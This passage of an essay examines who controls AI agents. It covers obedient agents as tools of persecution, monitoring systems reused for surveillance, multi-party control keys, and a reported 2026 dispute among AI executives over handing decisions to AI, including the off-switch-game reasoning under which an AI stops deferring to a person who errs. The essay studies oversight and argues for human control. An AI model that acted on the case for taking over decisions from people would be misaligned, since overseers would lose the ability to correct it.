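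A controllable system obeys its authorised controller, whoever that is. A government that wanted to persecute its critics would find agents useful if they were easy to monitor, never refused an order and stopped at once when told. Police officers and clerks can refuse to take part in persecution or tell a journalist about it. If obedient agents replaced them, the government would need fewer people to cooperate.

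Technology for monitoring AI agents can also be used to surveil people. US immigration agents already run about a million searches a year on FinCEN's database of suspicious-activity reports, according to Complex Systems. A model that can read ten million actions by AI agents a day could also read all four million reports, most of which are about people.

Cranefield and Oren quote the public administration scholar Bovens, who says one purpose of accountability is to prevent concentrations of power. They think this purpose probably matters less among software agents than in human society. But it matters a great deal for the people who command the agents, and secrecy makes it harder to achieve. Lawfare discusses Deeks's account of a "double black box", in which state secrecy surrounds AI that is already opaque. Government lawyers then struggle to judge whether an operation is legal, and Congress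 is less able to check the executive. The Pentagon's use of OpenAI's models is classified, and the Toda Peace Institute points out that the public cannot independently check whether the agreed limits work.

Engineers can divide control so that no single person has all of it. Suppose three parties each hold a key, at least two must approve any change to what a system may do, and each has a 5% chance of misusing its key in a year. If they act independently, the chance that at least two misuse their keys is about 0.7%. But if any one of them can stop the system, the chance of at least one wrongful stop is about 14%. That may be acceptable for a service that is easy to restart, but not for one that runs a power grid. Dividing the keys takes only ordinary engineering, but choosing who holds them is a political decision. The parties must actually be independent, since two keys held by one government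 provide no protection from it.

### The dispute over leaving decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI executives argued in public about whether people should keep control at all. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should, once this is safe. Supporters of this view argue that if AI can demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, people will die if its decisions are refused. They compare this to self-driving cars, saying people should drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer. Mills also quoted Dario Amodei as saying in February that society would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases".

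Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Critics fear that each sensible transfer of decisions to AI makes the next one easier, until people have given up control they never meant to give up.

Castro (2026) reported in Newsweek, in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. He also accused rivals of talking about human control without substantially changing what they build. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him, according to *Amodei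 says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026). Axios stood by its report, which included Anthropic's reply that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight and Amodei's remark that in many cases people would want to stay in charge.

The argument for handing over decisions resembles the off-switch game, in which it stops being worthwhile for the AI to wait for a person once she makes too many mistakes. The argument is persuasive for self-driving cars, because anybody can count crashes per mile and a city can withdraw the cars if the numbers get worse. It is much weaker for a decision such as how to distribute an economy's income. People disagree about what would count as a mistake, so no record of results could show that the AI decides better. A society that had forgotten how to make the decision itself might also be unable to take it back.

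Amodei allows for this by distinguishing tasks from government, but a long series of tasks can amount to government. An agency might let AI draft its rules, then rank the complaints about them, then decide which ones an official sees. Each step would be a task, and the official would still sign everything. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose biggest fear is that in five to twenty years people will "have no idea what is happening anymore". The critics are right about this danger, but Amodei is right that it applies to their own products, which automate the same kinds of work.

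Castro suggests that the executives may be closer in practice than their language implies. They broadly agree that AI should remain under human control and that it will do more of the work. They have not settled who decides where a task ends and government begins. That question is political, and the companies that sell the automation have a commercial interest in the answer.
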